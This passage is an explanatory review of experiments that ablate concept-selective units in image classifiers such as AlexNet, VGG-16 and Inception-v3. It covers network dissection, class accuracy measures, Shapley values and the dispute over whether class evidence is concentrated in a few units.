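# When removing a few concept-selective units destroys accuracy on one class

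## Units, concept labels, ablation and class accuracy

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". The standard design of the 2010s was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each turn the output of the layer below into new numerical maps of the image. Thousands of hidden units compute these maps. Training adjusts their weights to make the final labels correct, without assigning any unit a task, but some units end up responding strongly to things a person can name, such as snow or beds. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers switched off sets of one to twenty hidden units in older trained networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet). Overall accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on particular classes fell steeply. The conclusions we can draw about where the evidence for a class is located in a network depend on exactly what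 the researchers switched off and what they measured afterwards.

### What a unit computes

Each unit in a convolutional layer is a filter with one set of weights and one bias, which the network applies at every position of a grid over the image. At each position, the unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values in a small window, adds the bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Its output for one image is a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A unit in a fully connected layer outputs a single number per image.

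*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a VGG-16 network, which has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 × 14 map. The network sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365, a dataset with about 1.8 million training photographs and another 100 photographs per class for validation. It labels 53.3% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. The labels name only places, such as airfields and hangars, so any unit that detects airplanes learned to do so without an airplane label.

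### How network dissection names a unit

Network dissection is a procedure that gives each unit the name of a visual concept. In the 2020 version it begins with a threshold. For unit $u$, take the outputs $a_u(x,p)$ at every position $p$ of every image $x$, and find the value $t_u$ that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions. The region of an image where the unit exceeds $t_u$ counts as the region where it fires; since the unit's own map is coarse, the method enlarges it by interpolation before drawing the region. A separate segmentation network then marks which positions show each of 1,825 concepts: object classes, parts of objects, materials, colours. The score for unit $u$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union, or IoU:

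$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[\,s_c(x,p)\ \text{and}\ a_u(x,p) > t_u\,\right]}{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[\,s_c(x,p)\ \text{or}\ a_u(x,p) > t_u\,\right]}$$

Here $s_c(x,p)$ is true where the segmentation network finds the concept, and the probabilities are taken over all positions in all validation images. The numerator is the share of positions where the concept is present and the unit fires, and the denominator is the share where at least one of these holds. Suppose snow covers 2% of all positions, a unit fires on 1% of positions, and half of that 1% lies on snow. The overlap is 0.5%, the union is 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5%, and the IoU is 0.2. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU.

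IoU scores are low because the method counts each unit as firing on 1% of positions, whatever it detects. For a concept that covers 10% of positions, the IoU therefore cannot exceed 0.1, even if every firing lands on the concept. A unit with a low IoU can still be a fairly good detector. Unit 150 of conv5_3 is labeled "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. When Bau and colleagues applied a simple threshold to its peak output, it separated the two airplane classes of ImageNet (a dataset of photographs of single objects) from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Even the units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues chose to display from three architectures on the method's project page, *Network Dissection*, have IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293.

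Every unit has a best match among the 1,825 concepts, however weak, so a best match means little without a minimum score. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector only if its IoU is at least 4%. In conv5_3, they found units that matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, often with several units matching the same concept.

A unit's label also depends on the reference annotations it is compared with. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used a stricter threshold, the top 0.5% of activations, and 1,197 concepts from human-annotated images. They warned that a unit that detects something missing from the vocabulary will score badly, even if people can see its pattern clearly. The 2020 version has a larger vocabulary but replaces the human annotation with a segmentation network whose outlines are rough,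 with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

A concept label describes where a unit fires, but not whether later layers use the unit's output. To test this, experimenters ablate the unit by fixing its output at a constant for every image, then run the network on test images without retraining it. Engineers who compress networks can delete many units and recover the overall accuracy with further training, so a retrained network would no longer show what the original one depended on.

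The usual constant is zero. Bau and colleagues force the unit's output to zero; Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set its weights and bias to zero, which comes to the same thing. The main alternative is the unit's mean output over some set of images. A little algebra shows what the choice changes. Suppose that unit $k$ in the next layer computes the sum $z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj} a_j$ over the units $j$ below it. Fixing unit $u$ at the constant $c$ gives

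$$z_k = (b_k + w_{ku}\,c) + \sum_{j \neq u} w_{kj} a_j$$

Replacing a unit's output with a constant $c$ removes the information it carried about the particular image. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that the constant is then equivalent to a shift in the next layer's bias. Zero and the mean are close together for a unit that is inactive on most images. They are further apart for a unit with a high average output, so part of the damage may come from the shift rather than the lost information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, address this by searching for the constant that leaves the network performing best. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, the paper that started the dispute over selective units,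 chose zero because the mean did more damage in their tests.

To test whether a set of units is necessary for a class, an experimenter can remove the set, leave everything else in place, and check whether accuracy on the class falls. To test whether the set is sufficient, the experimenter can remove every other unit in the layer and check whether accuracy on the class holds up. A set can pass one test and fail the other. If a layer contains two copies of one snow detector, either copy may be sufficient and neither is necessary. Ablating one copy then has no effect, which could be misread as evidence that snow does not matter. If the network needs both snow and mountains to classify an image as "ski resort", both detectors are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

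Bau and colleagues ablated the units of conv5_3 one at a time and ranked them for each of the 365 classes by how much removing each unit lowered accuracy on that class in training photographs. They then measured the class's accuracy on validation photographs with the top 20 units removed, and again with only those 20 kept and the other 492 removed. Using separate photographs for ranking and testing guards against units that ranked high by chance. They chose the 20 units only for their effect on the class's accuracy, without using concept labels.

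### Four ways to count the damage

Take a test set with $K$ classes and $n_k$ images in class $k$, and let $A_k$ be the share of those images that the network labels correctly. Overall accuracy is the share of all images that it labels correctly:

$$A = \frac{\sum_k n_k A_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{and if every } n_k \text{ is equal,} \qquad A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A_k$$

When classes are of equal size, overall accuracy is the unweighted mean of the class accuracies. The class accuracy drop $D_k$ is the fall in $A_k$ after ablation, in percentage points, so the overall drop is the mean of all the $D_k$. Zhou and colleagues state this identity for ImageNet and Places, whose validation sets both have classes of equal size.

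A large drop in accuracy on one class barely changes overall accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues ablated one bed-selective unit in an AlexNet trained on Places, accuracy on the class "youth hostel" fell by 23 points. If accuracy on the other 364 classes had not changed, overall accuracy would have fallen by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

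Some classes gain a little when a unit goes, and in the mean those gains cancel losses elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the maximum class accuracy drop, which is the largest $D_k$ that the ablation of a given unit causes in any class. It is a figure about one class, and classes are small. With the 100 validation photographs per class that Bau and colleagues give for Places365, a single photograph is worth a whole point of class accuracy. (Zhou and colleagues give 200 per class, which would make it half a point.)

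Bau and colleagues use a different measure for single classes, balanced one-class accuracy. It treats the classifier as answering a yes-or-no question, "is this a ski resort?", and gives the two sides equal weight:

$$B_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of class-}k\text{ images accepted} + \text{share of all other images rejected}\right)$$

A network that never answers "ski resort" gets every ski resort wrong and correctly rejects every other scene, so it scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50%, no better than chance. Without the equal weighting, it would score 364/365, or 99.7%. If the rate of false "ski resort" answers stays the same, a 20-point drop in ordinary class accuracy lowers $B_k$ by 10 points, so drops on the two measures are not directly comparable.

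### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds dataset

The average accuracy on a class can hide failures on some of its images, and shortcuts cause failures of this kind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Work on individual units more often uses the word for the feature behind such a rule, which predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change.

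In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but does no better than guessing once location no longer goes with shape, because it had learned where the objects were. Test images drawn from the same source as the training images cannot reveal this, since location and shape give the same answers on them. The same problem can occur with photographs. If nearly all the cows in the training data stand on grass, a classifier can rely on the grass, and it then fails on a cow on a beach.

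Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to create such a situation on purpose. They cut birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest), and in the training set it matches the bird 95% of the time. A group is the set of images that share both a class and a background, so there are four. Sagawa and colleagues give the total, 4,795 training images, and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list all four counts, which agree with both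 figures:

| Class | Background | Training images | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 95% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 5% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 5% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 95% |

The same numbers also appear with the bird types swapped. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives 3,498 as the count of waterbirds on water, which cannot be right given the original figure of 56 waterbirds on land.

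Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so, as with the youth hostels, accuracy on the group could fall from 100% to 60% and lower the average by less than half a point. To measure accuracy on the rare groups properly, they split each kind of bird equally between land and water in the validation and test sets.

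Waterbirds is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). However, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labeled "waterbird" should be labeled "landbird", so some of the measured error on the rare groups may be unrelated to backgrounds.

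### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about how class evidence, the information in a layer that the network uses to assign an image to a class, is distributed across units. Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues argue that a few units carry most of the evidence for any one class, and that the concepts those units detect partly explain the network's classification. The opposing view, which goes back to Morcos and colleagues, is that the evidence is spread over many units and that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

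## The case that a class depends on a few units

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy a network loses when that unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues found the same in their own networks, but they argue that overall accuracy obscures the effect, because each unit matters to a handful of classes and accuracy on those classes can fall sharply. Their first evidence comes from removing single units. Later experiments removed small sets of units chosen for one class. The most telling experiment instead kept such a set and removed every other unit in the layer.

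### Single units in AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and the deeper ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes) and on Places (1.6 million images in 365 scene classes). They then ablated one unit at a time and tested the network on the validation images after each removal. The results cover both selective and unselective units because the researchers did not preselect which units to test.

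Unit 115 of conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, responds most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Another unit in the same network responds to waterfalls. Removing it lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

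The AlexNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results. When Zhou and colleagues ablated a unit that responds to wheels, the three classes that lost the most accuracy were all objects with wheels as important parts. Ablating a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have lettering on their sides. Each removal also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, but Zhou and colleagues could see no connection between those classes and what the unit detects. This difference suggests that the losses, unlike the gains, are not noise.

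Examples like these could be hand-picked, so the survey of whole layers is stronger evidence. For every unit, Zhou and colleagues recorded the maximum class accuracy drop, which is the drop in the class most affected by removing that unit. This drop was over 10 points for more than half of the units in conv5, and the largest was 50 points. Removing any single unit in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered the network's overall accuracy by less than one point.

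This measure favours large drops because it takes the worst result out of 365 classes. Each class has 200 validation photographs, so a drop of 10 points is a net loss of 20 photographs, and with so many classes, one could lose that many by chance. But chance cannot explain the whole effect, because removing random directions in the layer's activation space did less damage to single classes than removing the units did.

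### Removing five or ten units

Most classes keep most of their accuracy when any one unit is removed. To find out how much a class's accuracy depends on a small set of units, Zhou and colleagues removed units greedily from conv5 of the Places AlexNet. For each class separately, they removed the unit whose loss lowered that class's accuracy most, then repeated the search with that unit gone.

Repeating the search after each removal brings duplicate detectors to light, which a ranking drawn up once, from the intact network, would miss.

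On average, removing the five units chosen for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Average class accuracy in AlexNet starts at 50.6%, so these losses leave about 23% after five units and about 10% or less after ten. Among the classes that Zhou and colleagues plotted separately, accuracy fell very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made a negligible difference, so the damage depends on which units are removed.

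Zhou and colleagues do not mention using separate photographs to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy, so part of the drop may come from units that happened to matter for those particular images. They also do not report overall accuracy after the greedy removals, so it is unclear how well the network still recognized the other classes.

### Twenty units in VGG-16

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of conv5_3 in VGG-16 using training photographs, then used held-out photographs to test the effect of removing units. In their worked example, the class "ski resort", the four top-ranked units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

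| Units of conv5_3 left in place | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" | Overall accuracy, 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

Balanced accuracy understates the effect because it equals 50% plus only half the gap between how often the network answers "ski resort" for ski resorts and how often it does so for other scenes. That gap is 63 points in the intact network, 28 after the top four units are removed, and 7 after the top twenty are removed. The intact network can rarely mistake other scenes for ski resorts, so it probably recognizes about 63 of the 100 validation photographs of ski resorts. Removing 20 units, or 4% of the layer, leaves very little of that ability but lowers the network's overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

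The last experiment in the table is harder to explain away than the removals. Removing units may only break something the class's signal passes through, which wouldn't show where that signal comes from. Here Bau and colleagues zeroed 492 of the 512 units, leaving 20. The later layers had never received such input in training, yet they still separated ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as before, with a gap of 55 points compared with 63 in the intact network. Accuracy over all the classes fell to 2.1%, which would be expected if the other scenes needed units outside those 20.

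Removing the detectors for competing scenes may also make the network more likely to predict "ski resort". But balanced accuracy penalizes false alarms, so the 20 units must carry information that distinguishes ski resorts from other places.

Ski resorts may be an unusually easy case because they contain so much snow. Bau and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes, with a new list of 20 units each time. Removing the 20 units reduced balanced one-class accuracy to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by an average of 3.6 points, almost exactly the loss for ski resorts. On these averages, a class's 20 units are necessary for recognizing it and nearly sufficient.

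Those sets must overlap heavily, because 365 lists of 20 units have 7,300 places and there are only 512 units. On average, each unit appears on about 14 lists. A class can therefore depend on a few units that also serve many other classes. Bau and colleagues report that different classes draw on different combinations of units, and that most of the units important to a class correlate positively with it. Removing these units therefore takes away evidence for the class. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units improved accuracy.

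Bau and colleagues also found, without removing any units, that the units important to a class respond differently when an adversarial attack changes the network's answer. Such an attack searches for a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. One attack changed the network's label for a photograph from the correct "ski resort" to "bedroom". The snow, mountain, house and tree units then responded less. The units most important to "bedroom", which detect beds, people's heads and sofas, responded more, in parts of the photograph that contain none of these things.

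Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose peak output changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the target class. The attack changes only the pixels and is not given a list of important units. This is evidence against the idea that the units seem important only because zeroing them puts the network in an unnatural state. It is weaker evidence about how few units a class needs, since an attack can also change many other units slightly.

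### The Shapley value of a filter

Bau and colleagues ranked units by the effect of removing each one alone, and that ranking can fail when units duplicate or depend on one another. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) looked for a ranking that accounts for these interactions. They used the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the filters of a convolutional network (called units above), and the winnings are some measure of the network's performance.

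Let $N$ be the set of all filters and $V(S)$ the performance of the network when only the filters in $S$ are working. The Shapley value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

Each numerator is the improvement from adding filter $i$ to a particular set of other filters. The formula averages these improvements over sets of the same size, then averages the results over the sizes.

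An invented network with two filters shows what this achieves. Suppose that both filters detect stripes, and that the network recognizes 80% of zebras with either filter or both, but none without them. Removing one filter changes nothing, so a ranking by single removals would give both a score of zero. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the filters could join:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\{1\}) - V(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\{1,2\}) - V(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 80) = 40$$

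Filter 2 gets 40 as well. If instead one filter detects stripes and the other detects legs, and the network needs both to recognize any zebras, removing either filter lowers accuracy by all 80 points. The two single-removal scores then add up to 160, twice the accuracy that can be lost. The Shapley values are again 40 and 40, because they always add up to the performance that the filters contribute together, and interchangeable filters always get equal values. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish two filters that duplicate each other from two that are both needed, but they put both filters on the list in either case.

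Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, a deep network trained on ImageNet, with 17,216 filters before the layer that outputs the class scores. These filters have too many subsets to test them all, so they estimated the Shapley values by sampling. They removed the filters one at a time in a random order and recorded how much performance fell at each step. Averaged over more and more random orders, the drop from removing a filter approaches its Shapley value.

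Two shortcuts made the calculation feasible. It stopped once performance fell below a fixed floor and counted the remaining filters as contributing nothing. It also kept sampling only the filters whose place inside or outside the top 100 was still uncertain. Even so, ranking the filters for overall accuracy took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins the network, so the estimates mostly reflect what each filter contributes while the network is nearly whole. A filter with an exact duplicate gets credit only when the duplicate is removed first, which seldom happens before the network is ruined. The method accounts for interactions between filters better than single removals do, but it probably still undervalues redundant filters in a network of this size.

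### Filters for one class and filters for every class

To find the filters that matter to a particular class, Ghorbani and Zou measured performance as the share of that class's images labeled correctly. They first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, about 3,400, because filters that every class needs could otherwise have outranked those specific to a class such as carousel or zebra.

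For each of the four classes shown (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters, less than 0.25% of the network, sharply reduced recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. Accuracy on carousel was 20% after 10 filters were removed and 8% after 20. When the filters were chosen by neuron conductance, an alternative method that scores them using gradients, accuracy was 64% after 10 removals and 40% after 20.

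The filters respond to features plausibly related to their classes. One of the most important filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. Ghorbani and Zou show two filters for dumbbells. One responds to dumbbell-like shapes and the other to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show people holding them. Class-specific filters like these are more common in the deeper layers.

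Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters for a class on only 25 validation photographs and tested the removals on another 25, so an accuracy of 20% means five photographs were classified correctly and 8% means two. A few unlucky images cannot explain the collapse for carousels, but small differences between methods would mean little. Ghorbani and Zou write that every class has a small number of critical filters, but the four classes they chose to show cannot establish that for all 1,000. The experiment on all 365 scenes in VGG-16 is better evidence of how general the pattern is.

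The Inception-v3 results strengthen the case in other ways. Ghorbani and Zou fixed each removed filter at its mean output, whereas the groups led by Zhou and Bau set removed units to zero, so the effect does not depend on zeroing. Ghorbani and Zou also searched filters throughout the network instead of in a single layer. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values hurt accuracy on the four classes more than removing those that did the most damage when removed alone. Bau and colleagues chose their units by the second method, so their 20 units for a class may not be the most damaging 20 in the layer.

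The filters that Ghorbani and Zou had set aside behave differently. When they ranked all the filters by their contribution to overall accuracy, removing the top 10 cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 left it no better than random guessing. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference. They had far more data for this ranking, with 25,000 images for estimating the filters' contributions and another 25,000 for testing.

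More of these filters lie in the early layers, where they respond to simple properties such as white versus black or vertical stripes versus smooth surfaces. Some deeper ones respond to how colourful or crowded an image is. Almost any object class could depend on this kind of information. If an experimenter removed such a filter and tested accuracy only on zebras, it would seem to be a zebra filter, so a claim about one class needs a check on the others.

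These results also limit what one can generalize from AlexNet, where removing any single unit in the plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by less than a point. Removing ten filters from Inception-v3 lowered accuracy by a combined 36 points. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a test for finding units of this general kind, which ablates each neuron in turn and compares the neurons whose removal does the most damage with those that have the largest absolute weights.

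Ghorbani and Zou also found small critical sets for other kinds of behaviour, including a face classifier's errors on particular groups. In Inception-v3, they looked for the filters that adversarial attacks exploit. Removing 16 of them cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by seven points. The ranking of filters by their importance to attacks had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking by importance to overall accuracy, so which filters matter most depends on the behaviour being measured. Removing filters is a limited defence because, as Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge, an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack.

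### Later networks

Recent work has found similar damage in other networks, though it has not repeated all of Bau and colleagues' tests. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) ablated a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mostly for cats and their relatives. The paper reports a similar pattern in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of passing filters over it.

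Their study focuses on the penultimate layer, where some class-specific damage is almost guaranteed. Each neuron there feeds directly into the class scores, with a separate weight for each class. If neuron $u$ has output $a_u$ and its weight for class $k$ is $w_{ku}$, setting it to zero subtracts $w_{ku}a_u$ from the score for $k$, so the classes with large positive weights lose the most. The cat-eye neuron shows that the pattern extends to a newer architecture, but it is only one example and is weak evidence of how many neurons a class needs.

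Silencing groups of units chosen for what they respond to, rather than for the damage their removal causes, also produces specific losses. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes such an experiment with face-selective units. The more strongly those units responded, the more recognition suffered when the researchers silenced them, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces much more than its response to other categories, so units with similar preferences seem to feed into one another through the network. Because these groups span several layers, the experiment does not show whether silencing a few units would have been enough.

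Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, removed learned features instead of units. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of a ResNet-18 that classified only the classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that represents a layer's activity using a few active features at a time. Flovik found the feature most strongly associated with "church" and weakened the final-layer weights in proportion to each unit's share in that feature. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on the other classes. He got similar results in ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the side effects were larger but still limited.

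A feature of this kind is a direction in the layer's activation space and can involve many units. Flovik's result therefore supports the claim that a class can depend on a few features, which is weaker than the claim that it can depend on a few units. One dominant feature per class is also less surprising in a network with so few classes.

Flovik also found a feature that responded to tower-like shapes, both in churches and in old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left accuracy on churches largely unchanged. He suggests that the network can still recognize churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. A feature that fits a class well may therefore be unnecessary for recognizing it, which is why the experiments that remove whole sets of units matter to the argument.

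### The conclusion its holders draw

Zhou and colleagues consider their findings compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing one unit has little effect on overall accuracy but can seriously reduce accuracy on the few classes in which that unit specializes. They conclude that understanding a unit's function requires looking at individual classes, and that interpreting single units is worthwhile. Ghorbani and Zou describe a sparse structure of critical neurons, with one set for the whole network and others for particular classes.

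Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) make the strongest claim. On the project page for *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, they write that removing as few as 20 units "can destroy the network's ability to detect a ...". In the paper, they suggest that the network learned to detect objects such as snow and trees, without being taught to, because doing so helped it tell apart many of the hundreds of kinds of places it had to classify. On this account, the network recognizes a ski resort by first detecting snow, mountains, trees and houses, each with a few units, and later layers combine the results. Other scenes use other combinations of the same detectors. Bau and colleagues therefore interpret the detectors as breaking the recognition of each scene into "simpler sub-problems".

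## The case that selective units matter little

If a network recognizes a place by combining detectors, losing the units with the strongest preferences should do the most damage. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues reported results that go against this expectation. Later experiments went further by deleting selective units outright and by training networks that have hardly any.

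### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted an index that neuroscientists use to describe living neurons. They averaged each unit's output over the test images of each class, which gave them one mean per class. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the highest of a unit's class means and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean over all the other classes. The class selectivity index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

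CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. A unit with a mean output of 2.0 on frogs and 0.5 on the other nine classes has a selectivity index of (2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to frogs scores 1.

A very informative unit can have a low index. A unit that outputs 2.0 for every animal and zero for every vehicle separates the two perfectly, but its index is only 0.29 because five of the nine classes averaged in $\mu_{-\max}$ are also animals, which makes that average 10/9. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the index can miss units with information about many classes, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class. They got similar results.

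### Selectivity and damage in three networks

They tested a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose. The loss, which training minimizes, rises when the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They then ranked the units by selectivity and by the rise in loss, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

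On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect on accuracy when removed. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The CIFAR-10 correlation of −0.428 combines layers, however. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers. In the later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated. This result is more relevant to the dispute than the combined correlation because selectivity is highest in the later layers, and Zhou and colleagues found their bed and waterfall units in one of them.

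Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights. Engineers who shrink networks use this sum to choose which filters to delete, because it predicts fairly well how much deleting a filter will reduce accuracy. The two measures were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. They should be positively correlated if selectivity were also a good guide to which filters matter.

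Morcos and colleagues inferred from this that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that people who try to understand networks through such units may be misled. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, and did not know whether the result would extend to selectivity for features such as snow.

### Networks that memorize

In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues also tested how well networks tolerate the loss of arbitrary units. They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them image by image. They then removed units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on true labels. They were also more sensitive to random noise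 added to every unit.

The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images were more robust to unit removal than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues' explanation is that a network that has learned a general rule can store it compactly, whereas one that has memorized thousands of separate answers must use more of its capacity. A randomly chosen unit in the memorizing network is therefore more likely to hold information that its accuracy depends on. They call this a greater reliance on single directions, where a direction is the output of one unit or of a weighted combination of units.

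The networks that memorized their training data depended more on randomly chosen units, but this doesn't show that they kept the evidence for a class in a few particular units. A network that recognizes ski resorts with 20 of its 512 units would usually stay accurate on them after losing a few random units, as Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet did. The memorization results are therefore consistent with class evidence being either concentrated in a few units or spread across many. Morcos and colleagues link these results to selectivity only indirectly, through batch normalization, a training technique that made their networks both less selective and more robust to removing units.

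### Deleting selective units from a fully connected layer

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, reported that removing a selective unit can improve a network. They deleted single units from the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7 (4,096 units each), of AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. Both networks were trained on ImageNet. They tested on the five best-recognized validation photographs in each of the 1,000 classes and measured damage as the percentage change in the loss.

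Deleting a more selective unit tended to do less damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage in fc6 was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In fc7 it was much weaker, at −0.09 and −0.10. Kanda and colleagues give two examples from AlexNet's fc6. Deleting a unit with a selectivity of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.05%, and deleting one with a selectivity of 0.71 raised it by 0.29%.

These changes are tiny, and most deletions still made the network slightly worse. Among the more selective half of the units in AlexNet's fc6, only 597, or 29%, improved the network when deleted. The intact AlexNet also classified 99.4% of the images correctly, which left little room for new correct answers, so a lower loss mostly means more confidence in answers that were already right.

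"Non-selective" is also a relative term here. A unit with an index of 0.71 responds about six times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others on average (1.71/0.29 = 5.9), and a unit with an index of 0.96 responds 49 times as strongly. The comparison is therefore between strong and extreme preferences, and Kanda and colleagues suggest calling the less selective units "relatively non-selective".

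Kanda and colleagues then looked at which classes the 597 units affected. Deleting one of them typically raised the loss on the class it preferred and lowered the loss on the others. Both changes were tiny, but with 999 other classes, the total loss could fall even when the loss on the preferred class rose. When they deleted many units at once and varied the mix of those that remained, networks with both selective and non-selective units did better than networks with only one kind. These results go against the simplest reading of the paper's title.

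### Training a network to avoid selective units

All these experiments removed units from trained networks. During training, every other unit had adjusted to the presence of the removed units, so the damage shows what a particular network came to depend on, but it cannot show what the network would have learned if selective units had been unavailable from the start. Duplicate detectors can also hide this dependence.

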